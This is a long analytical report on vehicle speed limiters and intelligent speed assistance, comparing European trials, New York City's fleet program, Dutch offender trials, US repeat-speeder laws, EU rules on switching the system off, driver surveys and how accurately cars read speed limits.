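
Hjälmdahl found the same pattern in the speed records of 200 of the drivers. Those who had been fastest without the pedal were the most inclined to press through it. He concludes that the pedal works for people who want to keep to the limit and that deliberate speeders need a limiter. In his data, however, the pedal also slowed drivers who disliked it. On 70 km/h arterials, drivers who thought it was a bad idea slowed from 77.3 to 72.2 km/h, almost exactly as much as those who thought it was a good idea, who slowed from 74.9 to 69.7 km/h. Drivers who said the pedal spoiled their enjoyment slowed by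 5.3 km/h, nearly twice as much as the rest. The drivers who disliked the pedal were still faster than the others when using it, but they had also been faster without it.

Part of the measured drop in speed came from faster drivers leaving the trial. Of the 200 drivers, 28 asked to have the pedal removed early. Before it was activated, they had averaged 78.7 km/h on 70 km/h arterials, against 73.9 for those who stayed. Mean speed for the whole sample fell by 3.7 km/h, from 74.5 to 70.8, but the drop is 3.1 km/h when measured from the starting speed of the drivers who stayed. Asking for removal was the only way Lund's city drivers could deactivate the pedal. Some people had other reasons to quit, since 47% of the drivers said a system breakdown had sent them back to the workshop.

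### The effect wears off

By the last month, drivers had regained 30% of the lost speed on Lund's 70 km/h arterials and between 7% and about 20% on the 50 km/h arterials. The researchers at first thought these later speeds were stable.

Eriksson, Hjälmdahl and Várhelyi (2003), in *Uppföljning av effekten av aktiv gaspedal på körmönster* (a follow-up of the pedal's effect on driving), had complete records for 16 private motorists who chose to keep the pedal for another year. On 50 km/h arterials, this group had slowed from 50.4 to 47.6 km/h by the end of the main trial. After 17 to 23 months with the pedal, their speed had risen to 49.5 km/h, which erased two-thirds of the reduction. On main streets, the entire reduction had disappeared. More of it lasted on 70 km/h arterials, where speed rose by only 0.6 km/h after an initial fall of 5.3.

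Sixteen people is a very small sample, and without a comparison group the researchers can't rule out that everyone in Lund was driving faster by 2002. But these were volunteers who wanted the pedal and had mostly driven a little slower than the others to begin with. If the pedal's effect wore off for them, it would probably wear off sooner for people who were made to have one. Eriksson and her colleagues call the results alarming, and expect drivers to treat a voluntary pedal as a comfort feature they use when they feel like keeping to the limit.

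Warnings also become less effective over time. In Borlänge, another of the Swedish cities, 61 drivers had a device that warned them when they were speeding. Wallén Warner and Åberg found in *The long-term effects of an ISA speed-warning device on drivers' speeding behaviour* that the device at first greatly reduced the time most of them spent above the limit, but that this effect then shrank. The Swedish trials can't show whether the effect of pedal resistance lasts longer than that of a warning, because they differed in length, roads and drivers.

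A Belgian trial in Ghent also used a resisting pedal. The largest reduction in the share of distance driven above the speed limit was 9.7%, compared with 13.9% in Lund. The effect faded in both cities.

The Danish trial combined warnings with an insurance discount that drivers kept by not speeding. The share of distance they drove more than 5 km/h over the limit dropped from 14% to 4%. This is a large drop for a system that only warns, and the discount may explain much of it. *Stakeholder perspectives on the adoption and application of Intelligent Speed Assistance* (Day, Norman and colleagues, 2024) notes that the Danish researchers struggled to recruit drivers even with a financial incentive. Those who did sign up were presumably readier than most to slow down. The effect also shrank over time.

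### A limiter that drivers had to accept at each new speed limit

The drivers in Samantha Jamson's *Would those who need ISA, use it?* had the limiter on for about half of their driving time, far less than the drivers in the UK trials. Both limiters were on at the start of every drive. But when the speed limit changed, Jamson's drivers had to accept or reject the new limit, whereas drivers in the UK trials kept the limiter if they did nothing. Rejecting the new limit returned the car to normal, so Jamson calls the system in her study "opt-in".

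Jamson ran two small studies. Ten people drove a 35 km route in a simulator, once without the limiter and three times with it available. Eight others drove a real 70 km route, once without it and twice with it. She told the drivers to use the limiter as much or as little as they wished.

On real roads, drivers had the limiter on about 60% of the time. In urban 30 mph zones, the share of time they spent at least 10% over the limit fell from 18% to 13%. But on a rural 30 mph stretch straight after a 60 mph road, they used the limiter only 30% of the time and sped as much as before, about 38% of the time. Several said that traffic behind them made them uncomfortable about slowing down.

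Elsewhere, drivers who declined the limiter were mostly not speeding. They had it off for roughly 40% of their time on the road, but were speeding with it off for only about 10% of their total time. For the other 30%, they stayed within the limit, often because traffic kept them from going faster. Drivers in that position have little reason to accept or reject a limiter, so they are the ones whose use depends on the default. Switching from opt-in to opt-out would therefore increase use considerably but reduce speeding much less.

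Jamson provides only limited evidence that the drivers who most need the limiter use it least. On the road, the correlation between speeding and use was −0.43. With eight drivers, a correlation of that size would normally fall well short of statistical significance, so the calculation presumably counted several observations per driver. Self-reported speeding correlated more weakly with use (−0.20), and that correlation wasn't significant. In the simulator, neither measure predicted use, and the same driver could use the limiter for much more of one drive than the next. The larger samples in Lund and the UK support the claim better.

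Drivers on the road also used the limiter about 10% less during their second drive with it, about a week after the first.

The LAVIA limiter that drivers could switch off was off for just 6.8% of the time. It must have been on by default, because so many drivers hardly touched the switch. LAVIA's limiter and the British one, both opt-out, were in use for more than 90% of the driving, compared with 50% to 60% for Jamson's opt-in limiter. The default is a likely reason for the gap, but none of these researchers compared the two defaults in a single trial. Jamson's drivers were also on a set route in an unfamiliar car, while the LAVIA and British drivers were going about their daily lives for weeks or months, so the effect of the default could be much smaller than the gap.

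### The trials side by side

Only two of these comparisons tested both systems on the same drivers: display against limiter in LAVIA, and beep against pedal in Hungary and Spain. In the other trials, researchers compared driving with and without a single system. Those results show that each system had an effect, but ranking the Lund pedal against the British limiter, or opt-in against opt-out, requires comparing trials with different roads, measures and volunteers.

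None of the trials in the table tested a limiter without a permitted override. Day and colleagues cite a 2012 estimate that ISA in every car would cut serious road injuries by 3% if it only advised drivers, 12% if it intervened but drivers could override it, and up to 29% if it intervened without an override. The trials therefore offer no evidence for the largest increase, from 12% to as much as 29%.

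| Trial and system | Default | Effect on speed | Override or use rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAVIA, flashing display | Always on | Time above limit down 1.7 points | – |
| LAVIA, limiter with switch | On until switched off | Time above limit down about 4 points | Off 6.8% of time, kick-down 3.9% |
| LAVIA, "compulsory" limiter | Always on | Time above limit down about 4 points | Kick-down 5.3% of time |
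| Hungary and Spain, beep and pedal | – | Both cut speeds, the pedal more | – |
| Lund, resisting pedal | Always on in the city | Mean speed down 1 to 5 km/h by the last month, depending on road | Not counted; drivers reported more presses over time |
| Borlänge, warning device | – | Large early cut in time above limit, then a smaller one | – |
| Ghent, resisting pedal | – | Share of distance above limit down by up to 9.7% | – |
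| Denmark, warnings with discount | – | Distance more than 5 km/h over limit down from 14% to 4% | – |
| Jamson, limiter on real roads | On at start, then opt-in at each new limit | Time 10% or more over limit down from 18% to 13% in urban 30 mph zones | In use about 60% of time |
| UK trials, limiter | On, and returns after each override | 85th percentile down 2.5 mph on 30 mph roads | Overridden for 9% of distance |

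## New York City's fleet and repeat speeders, whose limiters have no off switch

Drivers in the British and French trials answered only to the researchers for their overrides. City employees in New York drive with limiters their employer controls, and several American states now impose limiters on repeat speeders. Overrides are infrequent in the few logs from supervised drivers. New York's drivers pressed the override button about 4.5 times per 1,000 miles. Drivers in a Dutch trial aimed at serious speed offenders pressed it about six times per 1,000 miles, and a handful of them made most of the presses.

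### A limiter the city controls

New York's Department of Citywide Administrative Services (DCAS) runs the city's fleet and manages the limiters centrally. It usually set the threshold at 11 mph above the posted limit and later at 10, with a cap of 65 mph on any road. DCAS provided the 15-second override button for emergencies, faults and times when driving much slower than other traffic could be dangerous, such as when merging onto a highway.

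Using the button for ordinary speeding would be tedious. The commuter in the earlier invented example pressed once and drove above the limit for 15 miles. In one of New York City's fleet cars at 60 mph, she would have to press about 60 times to cover the same distance. The city also tracks its vehicles live, and Yahoodik and colleagues point out that managers can remotely change the settings for a driver who keeps speeding and misuses the button.

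The program began with 50 vehicles in August 2022. By October 2024 it had 500, including dump trucks and school buses, and together they had driven 2.9 million miles with the limiter. The mayor's police detail and first responders are exempt, according to Streetsblog New York City's *City Workers Drove Slower in Speed Governor Pilot*, so the override figures exclude the drivers with the best reasons to speed.

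### Less extreme speeding, as much ordinary speeding

DCAS sponsored the 2024 evaluation, and one of its staff was a co-author, but unlike the UK trials, the study had a control group. Yahoodik and colleagues compared 270 vehicles that had the limiter with 270 that didn't, matching them as closely as they could by make, model, year and city agency. They used data from the 60 days before and after each limiter came on, and counted only time when the driver had an opportunity to speed. The table gives the share of that time spent more than 11 mph over the limit.

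| Speed limit | Limiter vehicles: before | After | Control vehicles: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 mph | 0.70% | 0.35% | 0.65% | 0.68% |
| 30 mph | 3.47% | 1.58% | 2.36% | 2.36% |
| 35 mph | 13.56% | 4.86% | 10.21% | 9.49% |
| 40 mph | 9.09% | 4.20% | 10.20% | 10.89% |
| 45 mph | 4.29% | 0.98% | 5.13% | 5.31% |
| 50 mph | 5.38% | 0.98% | 5.66% | 6.55% |
| **All roads** | **3.17%** | **1.14%** | **3.13%** | **3.43%** |

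Severe speeding fell by 64% in the vehicles with limiters and rose by about 10% in the others, so the season or the traffic can't explain the fall. Drivers spent as much time as before speeding by up to 11 mph, as expected, since the limiter doesn't act below that threshold.

Speeding fell least on 25 mph streets. A fixed margin of 11 mph lets a driver go 44% over the limit there, but only 22% over on a 50 mph road. The city's speed cameras use the same threshold on local streets, so drivers already had a reason to stay below it. Yahoodik and colleagues suggest testing a margin of 10% or 20% of the limit, or cutting the allowance to 5 or 6 mph on the slowest streets. Either change would limit more of the speeding that endangers pedestrians, but would also give drivers more occasions to press the button.

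### Why 99% compliance and a 64% cut describe the same driving

The city announced in *Mayor Adams Announces Results of Successful Pilot Program to Reduce Speeding* (2023) that drivers of the first 50 vehicles complied with speed limits 99% of the time. Streetsblog New York City noted that compliance meant staying within the limiter's settings, some of which allowed speeds above the posted limit.

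The later evaluation also found 99% compliance, but that figure is weak evidence of the limiter's effect because it includes city driving that the researchers did not count as an "opportunity to speed." About 21% of recorded driving met their conditions for such an opportunity, and 92% took place inside the city, so these opportunities made up about 22.5% of city driving. After the limiter came on, drivers were over the threshold for 1.14% of that time, or 0.26% of all their city driving. Yahoodik and colleagues therefore report 99.74% compliance.

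The same arithmetic works for the period before the limiter, assuming that drivers had about as much opportunity to speed then.

| Share of time within the threshold | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| When the driver could speed | 96.83% | 98.86% |
| All driving in the city | about 99.3% | 99.74% |

Drivers were therefore about 99% compliant before the limiter was activated. The limiter cut severe speeding, which was already rare, by nearly two-thirds. Both headline figures are correct, but the 64% is the better measure of what the device did. The limiter was on for 191,101 of the 894,938 miles that the evaluation describes as driven with it. The rest were driven by control vehicles or before activation.

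### Vehicles with a record of speeding

In July 2024 DCAS fitted limiters to vehicles with a history of camera tickets or speeding alerts. Yahoodik and colleagues compared the speeds of 130 of these vehicles in the 30 days before and after installation. Time spent more than 11 mph over the limit fell by 49%, while time spent up to 11 mph over rose slightly. Drivers who used to go 20 mph over may have settled just below the 11 mph threshold.

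The researchers call these results preliminary, and the 49% is probably somewhat too high. DCAS chose 84 of the vehicles because they had triggered many speeding alerts. Vehicles picked after an unusually bad spell tend to improve anyway, and this group had no controls to show by how much. The same problem affects the finding that the worst vehicles improved most often. In the main group, 109 of the 115 worst improved, compared with 89 of the 116 best, but vehicles that start with almost no severe speeding have little room to improve. The records also track vehicles rather than drivers, and a shared city car may have several drivers.

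### Counting the presses

The City of New York reported that drivers pressed the override button about 600 times in the first four months, over some 133,400 miles. That is 4.5 presses per 1,000 miles, or 12 per vehicle. At 15 seconds each, the presses add up to at most two and a half hours of override for the fleet of 50.

Streetsblog New York City reports that the vehicles averaged 26 mph before the pilot. At that speed, they would have driven for about 5,100 hours. Drivers would have pressed the override once every eight or nine hours, and it would have been active for no more than 0.05% of the time. Drivers with the French LAVIA limiter used the kick-down at least five times an hour.

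Part of the gap comes from New York's high threshold, since a driver has no reason to override a limiter that isn't holding him back. In the UK trials, the distance people drove with the limiter overridden was between a fifth and a half of the distance they had previously driven over the limit. In New York, drivers had been over the threshold for about 0.7% of their time in the city, so the equivalent ratio is about 7%. The comparison is rough, because it combines the early pilot with the later, larger sample, and because some of the first 50 limiters held vehicles to the posted limit itself. But it suggests that the threshold explains only part of the gap, and that the 15-second cut-off or the employer's supervision explains much of the rest.

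The override button seems to have caused little of the severe speeding that remained. Overrides could account for at most a fifth of the 0.26% of driving time still spent over the threshold. Rolling downhill, entering a zone with a lower limit and map errors could all have contributed to the rest.

A trade report, Automotive Fleet's *NYC Fleet Presents Preliminary Data on Speed Limiter Pilot*, gives a far lower override rate that doesn't match the vehicles' mileage. It counted 498 presses, "or 0.13 times for every 1,000 miles driven", when the vehicles had driven just over 70,000 miles, which works out to about 7 presses per 1,000 miles. At the printed rate, 50 vehicles would have driven 3.8 million miles in a few months, more than all 500 vehicles had driven two years later. The 0.13 may be presses per vehicle per day, which would fit about 11 weeks of driving, but that is a guess.

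Together, the trade report's totals and the city's show that drivers pressed the button less over time. They pressed it 498 times in the first 70,000 miles and only about 100 times in the next 63,000, so the rate fell from about 7 per 1,000 miles to about 2. The city also said that most presses came in the early weeks, as drivers tested the device and got used to it. In the UK trials, by contrast, overriding rose with experience. New York's managers were correcting the map as they went, so drivers had fewer false alarms to override, and drivers may also have realised that their employer could see the log.

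DCAS said it would study why drivers pressed the button, but the 2024 evaluation contains no count of presses. The best estimate for New York therefore comes from 50 vehicles in their first four months, and the program has since grown tenfold.

### Other fleets often leave out the button

In *Intelligent speed assistance in fleet management* (2026), Yahoodik, Epstein and colleagues report on conversations with 13 American fleets, eight of which had used or piloted a limiter. Of the seven that said whether drivers could override it, four allowed no override, so their override rate is zero by design.

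The three fleets that allowed overrides usually limited them. An override lasted 10 or 30 seconds, for example, and a driver might get two per trip or have to wait two minutes between them. Only one of the three, still in a pilot, let drivers exceed the speed limit without an override. Two fleets set the limiter at exactly the posted limit because they feared that any margin would look like tolerance of speeding if a crash led to a lawsuit.

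Drivers in all but one fleet disliked the limiters at first, and two fleets lost a very small number of drivers over them. In another fleet, some drivers refused to take out vehicles with a limiter after it had applied the wrong speed limit. A driver without an override button can't correct such a mistake. Seven fleets had trouble with wrong limits, often where a highway ran beside a slower road, and most of them said they fixed each error within a day.

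Managers reported little or no tampering. One fleet had to move its devices inside the dashboard after drivers interfered with them, two others put them there from the start, and two regularly checked that the devices were working. None of the fleets with limiters mentioned a need for disciplinary procedures, but both fleets whose systems only warned drivers had set up or proposed penalties for repeated speeding. The researchers attribute this difference to limiters preventing most of the speeding that managers would otherwise have to punish.

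This is weak evidence about drivers, because the researchers spoke to managers, who had chosen to take part and had an interest in defending their limiter programs. It does show that most of the employers that answered preferred to remove or ration the override rather than trust drivers to use it sparingly.

An employer alone probably doesn't restrain drivers, since fleet drivers in the UK trials overrode their limiters about as much as private motorists did. New York's drivers had an employer who owned the limiter, could see the log and could change the settings. Nobody has compared supervised and unsupervised drivers using the same limiter, so the effect of supervision can only be inferred from trials that also differed in other ways.

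### Dutch speeders with an emergency button

The Dutch transport ministry wanted to know whether a limiter could serve as a penalty for serious speed offenders. *Snelheidsslot en snelheidsmonitor* ("speed lock and speed monitor"; van der Pas, van Ingen and de Wildt, 2012) evaluated a trial with 51 drivers, none of whom was under a court order. They had answered adverts and leaflets, some of which police handed out at roadside checks, and received €300. The organisers could not recruit from official records of offences, partly for privacy reasons. Only 23 of the 51 met the researchers' test for a serious offender, which was having exceeded a limit by more than 50 km/h or having driven more than 4% of their distance at 20 to 50 km/h over.

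Twenty-five drivers had a "speed lock", a limiter set 3 or 5 km/h above the speed limit. The other 26 had a "speed monitor", which beeped when they sped and imposed a lock of 15 to 60 minutes if they kept speeding. The devices recorded silently for about two months, were active for three, and then recorded silently for two more. The drivers believed recording began only when the device became active, so the first period probably reflects their normal driving better than the UK trials could.

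Neither device had an off switch, but both had an emergency button that worked only while the limiter was holding the car back. Pressing it suspended the limiter for 15 to 90 seconds. The screen turned red, and after the first 15 seconds the device beeped every two seconds if the car was still over the limit. At the end of the trip, the screen prompted the driver for a reason. Staff checked every claim of a wrong speed limit or a fault and spoke to five drivers who pressed the button unusually often.

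The table covers the drivers with the speed lock. It leaves out button presses that staff accepted as responses to a wrong speed limit or a fault.

| Roads | Distance with lock active | Presses | Marked "emergency" by the driver | Presses per 1,000 km |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built-up areas | 25,666 km | 393 | 161 | 15.3 |
| Rural roads | 23,240 km | 51 | 32 | 2.2 |
| Motorways and other fast roads | 77,872 km | 49 | 34 | 0.6 |
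| **All** | **126,778 km** | **493** | **227** | **3.9** |

The overall Dutch rate is about 6 presses per 1,000 miles, close to New York's 4.5, although the Dutch limiter cut in much sooner and the Dutch count leaves out the justified presses. Few of the claimed emergencies can have been real, because at the rate drivers claimed them, someone who drives 12,000 miles a year would have about 35 emergencies that required breaking the speed limit.

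British drivers overrode the limiter most on motorways, where Dutch drivers rarely did. This is probably largely because Dutch drivers had to press the override button again every minute and a half and listen to beeping in between, while a British override had no time limit. A time limit on each override seems to discourage sustained speeding more than short bursts in town.

Dutch drivers could also speed on motorways by setting cruise control above the limit. The lock, like the UK limiter, intercepted the pedal signal, which cruise control doesn't use. The organisers discovered this while designing the trial, so they banned cruise control in the contract, built in a way to detect it and confronted drivers who used it. A court would need a device without this gap, because people sentenced to a limiter would have less reason to keep a promise not to use cruise control.

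Across both devices, 15 drivers never pressed the button and ten made 80% of the presses. Eight of those ten were serious offenders. Use of the button fell over the weeks, as it did in New York, but mainly among the other drivers. Supervision may therefore work least well on the people a court would order to use a limiter.

Van der Pas, Kessels and colleagues (2014), in *Intelligent speed assistance for serious speeders*, warn that offenders' frequent use of the override button might seriously weaken the system. But on fast roads in this trial, the share of distance that drivers with the lock covered at more than 20 km/h over the limit fell from nearly 10% to about 0.15% once the lock was active. The warning applies more to drivers who haven't volunteered and to a program in which nobody calls the drivers who use the button most.

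The lock's effect disappeared when the researchers switched it off. This table gives the share of distance in built-up areas driven more than 5 km/h over the limit.

| Device | Before | Active | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed lock | 26.5% | 5.4% | 25.1% |
| Speed monitor | 27.8% | 9.1% | 20.0% |

On 120 km/h roads, the lock drivers' 85th percentile speed ended up at 130 km/h, compared with 128 before. The monitor had more carry-over, perhaps because its users had to watch their own speed to avoid the beep and the temporary lock. About half of the lock drivers said they had paid less attention to speed limit signs. Van der Pas, van Ingen and de Wildt concluded that the lock suits punishment and the monitor suits education, but considered neither ready for use, partly because both were too easy to cheat.

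### Limiters for repeat speeders in the United States

American lawmakers have begun requiring speed limiters for some drivers, partly because of a crash that killed nine people, in which a driver with a history of speeding ran a red light at 103 mph. In February 2024 the District of Columbia passed the country's first such law, which, according to Yahoodik and colleagues, requires limiters for drivers convicted of speeding or reckless driving. Several states followed in 2025, according to Hurd's *States Are Forcing Speed-Limiter Devices on 'Super Speeders'* (2026).

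Virginia's judges can now order a limiter, according to Carscoops' *Caught Doing 100 MPH In Virginia?* (2026). Illinois followed in June 2026 with a law for drivers who commit two qualifying speeding or reckless driving offences within 12 months. Neveau (2026), in *New Illinois law will require speeders to install limiters in vehicles*, describes it as an alternative to licence suspension and says that Washington has passed a similar law. Illinois drivers pay for the program themselves, with exceptions for people on low incomes. New York has also enacted a state measure on repeat speeders, according to *New York advocates and lawmakers honored for work on speed-limiter law* (2026).

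Other states are still considering the idea. Michigan lawmakers are drafting a bill that would add a limiter to fines or a suspended licence, as Daily Press' *Tougher speeding law is in development* (2026) reports. A Missouri bill would make it an alternative punishment for drivers with several speeding tickets, according to KIX 105.7's *Missouri Considering GPS Device to Slow Down Speeders?*

Drivers could treat a limiter differently depending on whether it replaces a licence suspension or is added to one. Someone who keeps his licence only because he accepted a limiter has a strong reason not to tamper with it, provided that a court or agency would find out and act. He has less to lose if the limiter is an extra penalty. In either case he can avoid the limiter by driving another car, and his own car's override log would not record that.

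The rules on overriding matter as much as the rules on who gets a limiter. An override with no time limit could defeat the limiter's purpose on a motorway. A strict ration of overrides would stop the heaviest users but leave drivers stuck when the map has the wrong speed limit. The Dutch compromised by letting drivers override the limiter, asking them for a reason and checking their answers, which required a staff for 51 drivers.

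## Europe's compulsory speed warning, which drivers may switch off on every trip

The limiters in New York's fleet and in the Dutch trial had no off switch, but European law requires one. Since July 2024, every new car, van, bus and truck registered in the EU has needed intelligent speed assistance (ISA), which drivers can switch off at the start of every trip. Nobody outside the European Commission and the car industry knows how many do. In surveys, between a fifth and three-fifths of drivers admit to switching off at least one driver assistance system, and much of that range comes from differences in how the surveys count.

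### What the law requires

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2019/2144* (2019) made ISA compulsory for new models from 6 July 2022 and for all newly registered vehicles from 7 July 2024. Older vehicles are exempt, so ISA spreads only as owners replace them. The UK had not adopted the rule by early 2025, but most cars sold there run software designed for both markets, according to the British consumer organisation Which?

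The system must alert drivers when they exceed the speed limit but still let them go faster, which rules out a limiter they cannot override. Drivers must also be able to switch the system off, but it must turn back on the next time they start the vehicle.

The European Commission's technical rules let carmakers choose between four kinds of feedback.

| Feedback | When it starts | How long it can last |
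|---|---|---|
| Flashing light, then a sound | Light within 1.5 seconds, sound after 3 to 6 | Sound stops after 5 seconds at most |
| Flashing light, then a pedal that vibrates or pushes back | Light within 1.5 seconds, pedal after 3 to 6 | Pedal stops after 12 seconds at most |
| Pedal that pushes back, with no light | Within 1.5 seconds | 20 seconds at most |
| Speed control, which cuts engine power | Within 1.5 seconds | Until the driver overrides it or slows down |

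In the first two, the delay depends on how far over the limit the car is. Suppose someone drives at a steady 55 km/h in a 50 zone in a car that uses sound. The light flashes almost at once, the beeping starts after five seconds and stops within another five, and the light can stop five seconds after that. The warning is over about 15 seconds after he passed 50. The car won't warn him again until he drops below the limit or enters a zone with a lower one, though lifting his foot off the pedal and pressing it again can also reset the warning. Ignoring this kind of ISA therefore takes less effort than switching it off.

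The speed control option is a limiter that the driver can override by pressing the accelerator harder. Carmakers may not require the driver to floor the pedal, although a driver can choose that stricter setting. The limiter comes back on when the car is back at the limit, when the limit drops, or when the driver has kept his foot off the pedal for more than six seconds. Drivers in the Dutch trial could use cruise control to get round the lock. Under the European rules, if cruise control is holding the car above the limit, the system must slow the car or warn the driver with a light and a sound.

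European cars react much sooner than New York's, which allow a margin of 10 or 11 mph over the limit. Carmakers can allow a tolerance of 3% plus 1 km/h, so on a 50 km/h road the warning has to begin by about 52.5 km/h on the speedometer. Many drivers who consider themselves law-abiding will set it off several times a day.

### An off switch with a short memory

Drivers can switch off the whole system, or only its warning or speed control. Carmakers can also let them silence the sound and keep the flashing light. The car must show a constant signal if the whole system is off, but a ten-second signal is enough if only part of the system is off.

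The law discourages switching the warning off mainly by requiring it to turn back on each time the car starts. A driver who makes two trips a day and never wants the warning has to switch it off about 700 times a year.

The European Parliament and Council require "a sequence of actions" to switch off emergency braking or lane keeping, but they set no such requirement for intelligent speed assistance (ISA). The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC) asked for one when the Commission published its draft rules, partly so that drivers would see the difference between overriding the system for a moment and switching it off. ETSC also wanted to allow only two kinds of feedback, pedal resistance and speed control, each with a light.

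ETSC objected mainly to the sound, citing a survey by ACEA, the European carmakers' association, which suggested that drivers would be 90% likely to switch off a system that beeps. The European Commission acknowledged in 2021 that people had raised the risk of annoyance in its consultation. It kept the sound as an option and capped it at five seconds.

The choice of feedback matters because forecasts of ISA's benefits vary widely. *Anioł stróż z przyciskiem „off”. Dlaczego kierowcy wyłączają asystenta prędkości?* (2026), in the Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita, reports that ETSC has cited an estimate that ISA in every vehicle, even with an override, could eventually cut road deaths by 20%. Day and colleagues cite a 2012 estimate that purely advisory ISA would cut serious injuries by only 3%. European law accepts either type, and neither prevents deaths or injuries while it is switched off.

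### The missing usage figures

The Commission should already know how often drivers switch ISA off. Carmakers must report the on/off and override shares, and the average time between the system coming on and the driver switching it off. They must also break down the on and off figures by sound, vibration, pedal resistance and speed control, which would show what drivers tolerate. National approval authorities had to combine the figures and send them to the Commission at least every six months for two years from 7 July 2024. The Commission said an assessment of the different kinds of feedback should be ready by the end of 2025.

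It appears to have published neither the figures nor the assessment, and no carmaker seems to have released its own figures. Any figures that do appear may not represent ordinary drivers, because carmakers can collect the data from test vehicles or from owners who agree to share it. An owner who switches off the warning every morning is probably less likely to agree.

The European Commission's *Report on the Implementation of the EU Road Safety Policy Framework* (2026) says that getting drivers to accept assistance systems is "key to their success". It also complains that carmakers rarely share in-vehicle data for road safety purposes. ETSC (2026) has welcomed the plan for a fuller evaluation of the vehicle safety law, due by 7 July 2027. The evaluation must cover ISA's accuracy and error rate in real driving and how convenient users find the new systems, but the law doesn't specifically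 require it to report deactivation rates.

### What drivers tell surveys

Until then, the main evidence from Europe is drivers' own reports. Which? surveyed 1,561 UK car owners between 10 and 13 January 2025 and weighted the answers to represent the adult population. It asked about five systems, and 54% of respondents said they turned off at least one at least some of the time. Among users of each system, 46% said they sometimes switched off speed assistance, 42% lane keeping, 34% emergency braking, 32% drowsiness monitoring and 30% blind-spot monitoring.

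The German Road Safety Council commissioned a survey of more than 500 truck drivers, and 59% said they did not use their assistance systems continuously, according to ETSC's *HGV safety systems frequently deactivated by drivers, according to German survey* (2026). They switched off lane keeping the most, at 56%, compared with 16% for ISA and 5% for emergency braking.

Almost one in five Australian drivers told the insurer AAMI that they had turned off some of their car's assistance systems, according to Smy's article *Australian drivers are turning off “annoying” safety systems, study shows*. Smy gives the sample as more than 480,000 claimants, which would be enormous for a survey, so the number may refer to the claims that AAMI analysed.

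| Who answered | What counted | Any system | Speed assistance |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK car owners | Switching off at least some of the time | 54% | 46% of users |
| German truck drivers | Not using the systems continuously | 59% | 16% |
| Australian insurance customers | Having turned off some systems | Almost 20% | – |

Trans.info's *More than half of truck drivers disable driver assistance systems* splits the German council's headline figure of 59% into 19% who switch systems off frequently and 40% who do so occasionally. The first group alone matches the Australian figure, so the last two rows don't establish that German truck drivers are three times as resistant as Australian motorists.

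The Australians were also answering their own insurer, and people who have just made a claim may not want to admit to switching off the emergency braking. Some of them presumably drove older cars that didn't have it.

The group a percentage is based on can change the figure just as much. Imagine 100 drivers, 60 of whom have speed assistance. Thirty have switched it off at some point, including ten who do so on most trips. A survey could truthfully report that 50% of users have switched it off, that 30% of drivers have, or that 10% of drivers do so regularly. If it also asked about lane keeping and counted anyone who had switched off either system, the result would be higher still.

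It is unclear from the reports whether the German survey's 16% is a share of all the drivers or only of those whose truck had ISA. Many trucks on the road are older than the 2024 rule, so they may not have ISA. If only a third of the drivers had it and the 16% refers to everyone, about half of those who had it were switching it off, close to the British figure. About 12% of the drivers didn't know exactly which systems their truck had, so some could not have answered reliably under either reading.

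If the 16% does refer only to drivers with ISA, a plausible reason truck drivers mind the system less is that they may hear few warnings on fast roads. European rules suspend the ISA warning when a truck is within 9 km/h of the top speed its governor allows, unless the limit comes from an explicit sign that applies to trucks.

None of these surveys measures how much people drive with the system off. In the French LAVIA trial, the limiter was off only 6.8% of the time, yet more than half of the drivers could have told Which? that they sometimes turned it off. The British 46% could likewise represent a small or large share of driving.

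### What inspectors found in parked cars

Cox and colleagues avoided the problem of wording by inspecting nearly 2,400 vehicles at American dealerships. Lane departure systems were on in 87% of the vehicles that had them, compared with 51% in a similar study eight years earlier, according to Autobody News' *More Drivers Embracing ADAS Features Like Lane Departure Prevention, Speed Alerts*. Front crash prevention was on in 94%, although some cars don't let the driver switch it off.

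American inspectors found lane keeping switched off in 13% of cars, which is compatible with the much higher figures from the surveys. If 42% of drivers switch it off, as in the UK survey, and each of them does so on a third of trips, an inspector would find it off in 14% of cars at any given moment.

Cox credited the rise from 51% to 87% to better designs, which she said were "a little harder to turn off and a lot less annoying", and to growing acceptance of crash avoidance systems in general. Drivers who leave the system on because it bothers them less may well be responding to it, while those who leave it on because they can't find the setting may be ignoring it. It's unclear from the inspection which reason applies, since carmakers made the systems less annoying and harder to turn off over the same years.

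Speed alerts had the widest gap in the study, with the light on in about 70% of vehicles and the sound on in 14%. The sound was therefore off in 86% of the cars that had it, close to the 90% that the European carmakers' survey had predicted. The match may be partly luck, because some cars may have left the factory with the sound off, without their owners ever rejecting it.

The American figures don't predict how many European drivers will switch off a sound that comes back every time they start the car. Some drivers who would silence it permanently won't bother to do so twice a day, while others will make it a routine part of starting the car.

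### How often cars misread the limit

Drivers have a good reason to switch off a warning that is often wrong. Thatcham Research, a British body that assesses vehicle risk for insurers, drove three cars on real roads to measure how often their speed warnings were wrong. *Thatcham Research Calls for ISA Testing Reform* (Salisbury, 2026) gives the results for the worst and best cars.

| | Share of distance with the right limit | Share of limit changes read correctly |
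|---|---|---|
| Worst car | 91.3% | 74.3% |
| Best car | 98.39% | 90.3% |

The European approval test uses the first measure. The worst car would have met the test's 90% standard for the whole route, though a car must also reach 80% on each type of road. Thatcham wants regulators to count limit changes as well, because drivers notice mistakes when the limit changes.

The same car can produce both figures. Suppose a 100 km route has 50 changes of limit, and the car gets 13 of them wrong, correcting itself after an average of 670 metres. It displays the wrong limit for just under 9 km and scores 91% by distance, although the driver has seen 13 mistakes in one journey.

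Some of those mistakes would prevent a warning. One Which? respondent said that her Hyundai had shown a limit of 80 mph in a 30 mph zone. Other mistakes cause false alarms, and the organisation's own car expert had cars warn him that he was 50 mph over the limit. Thatcham's cars displayed limits that don't exist on British roads, including 5 mph, which would trigger a warning almost everywhere, and 100 mph, which would trigger one almost nowhere. The share of limits that are misread is therefore higher than the share that produce false alarms, which Salisbury doesn't report.

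Real driving can also be harder than the approval test, which doesn't require a car to read signs that are damaged or obscured by leaves or fog. The system may become less accurate as the car ages. Carmakers have to keep it reliable for 14 years, but after seven they can charge for map updates, and some owners won't pay.

False alarms bother careful drivers most. Suppose the car in the example gives five false alarms on its 100 km route. A driver who exceeds the limit twice gets seven warnings, five of them false, and could reasonably conclude that the system is useless. For someone who exceeds it 40 times, only five of the 45 warnings are false. ETSC calls the result of frequent warnings and errors "alarm fatigue", a problem that doctors also face with prescription alerts. In the German survey, 53% of the truck drivers found warnings, interventions or false alarms distracting or annoying.

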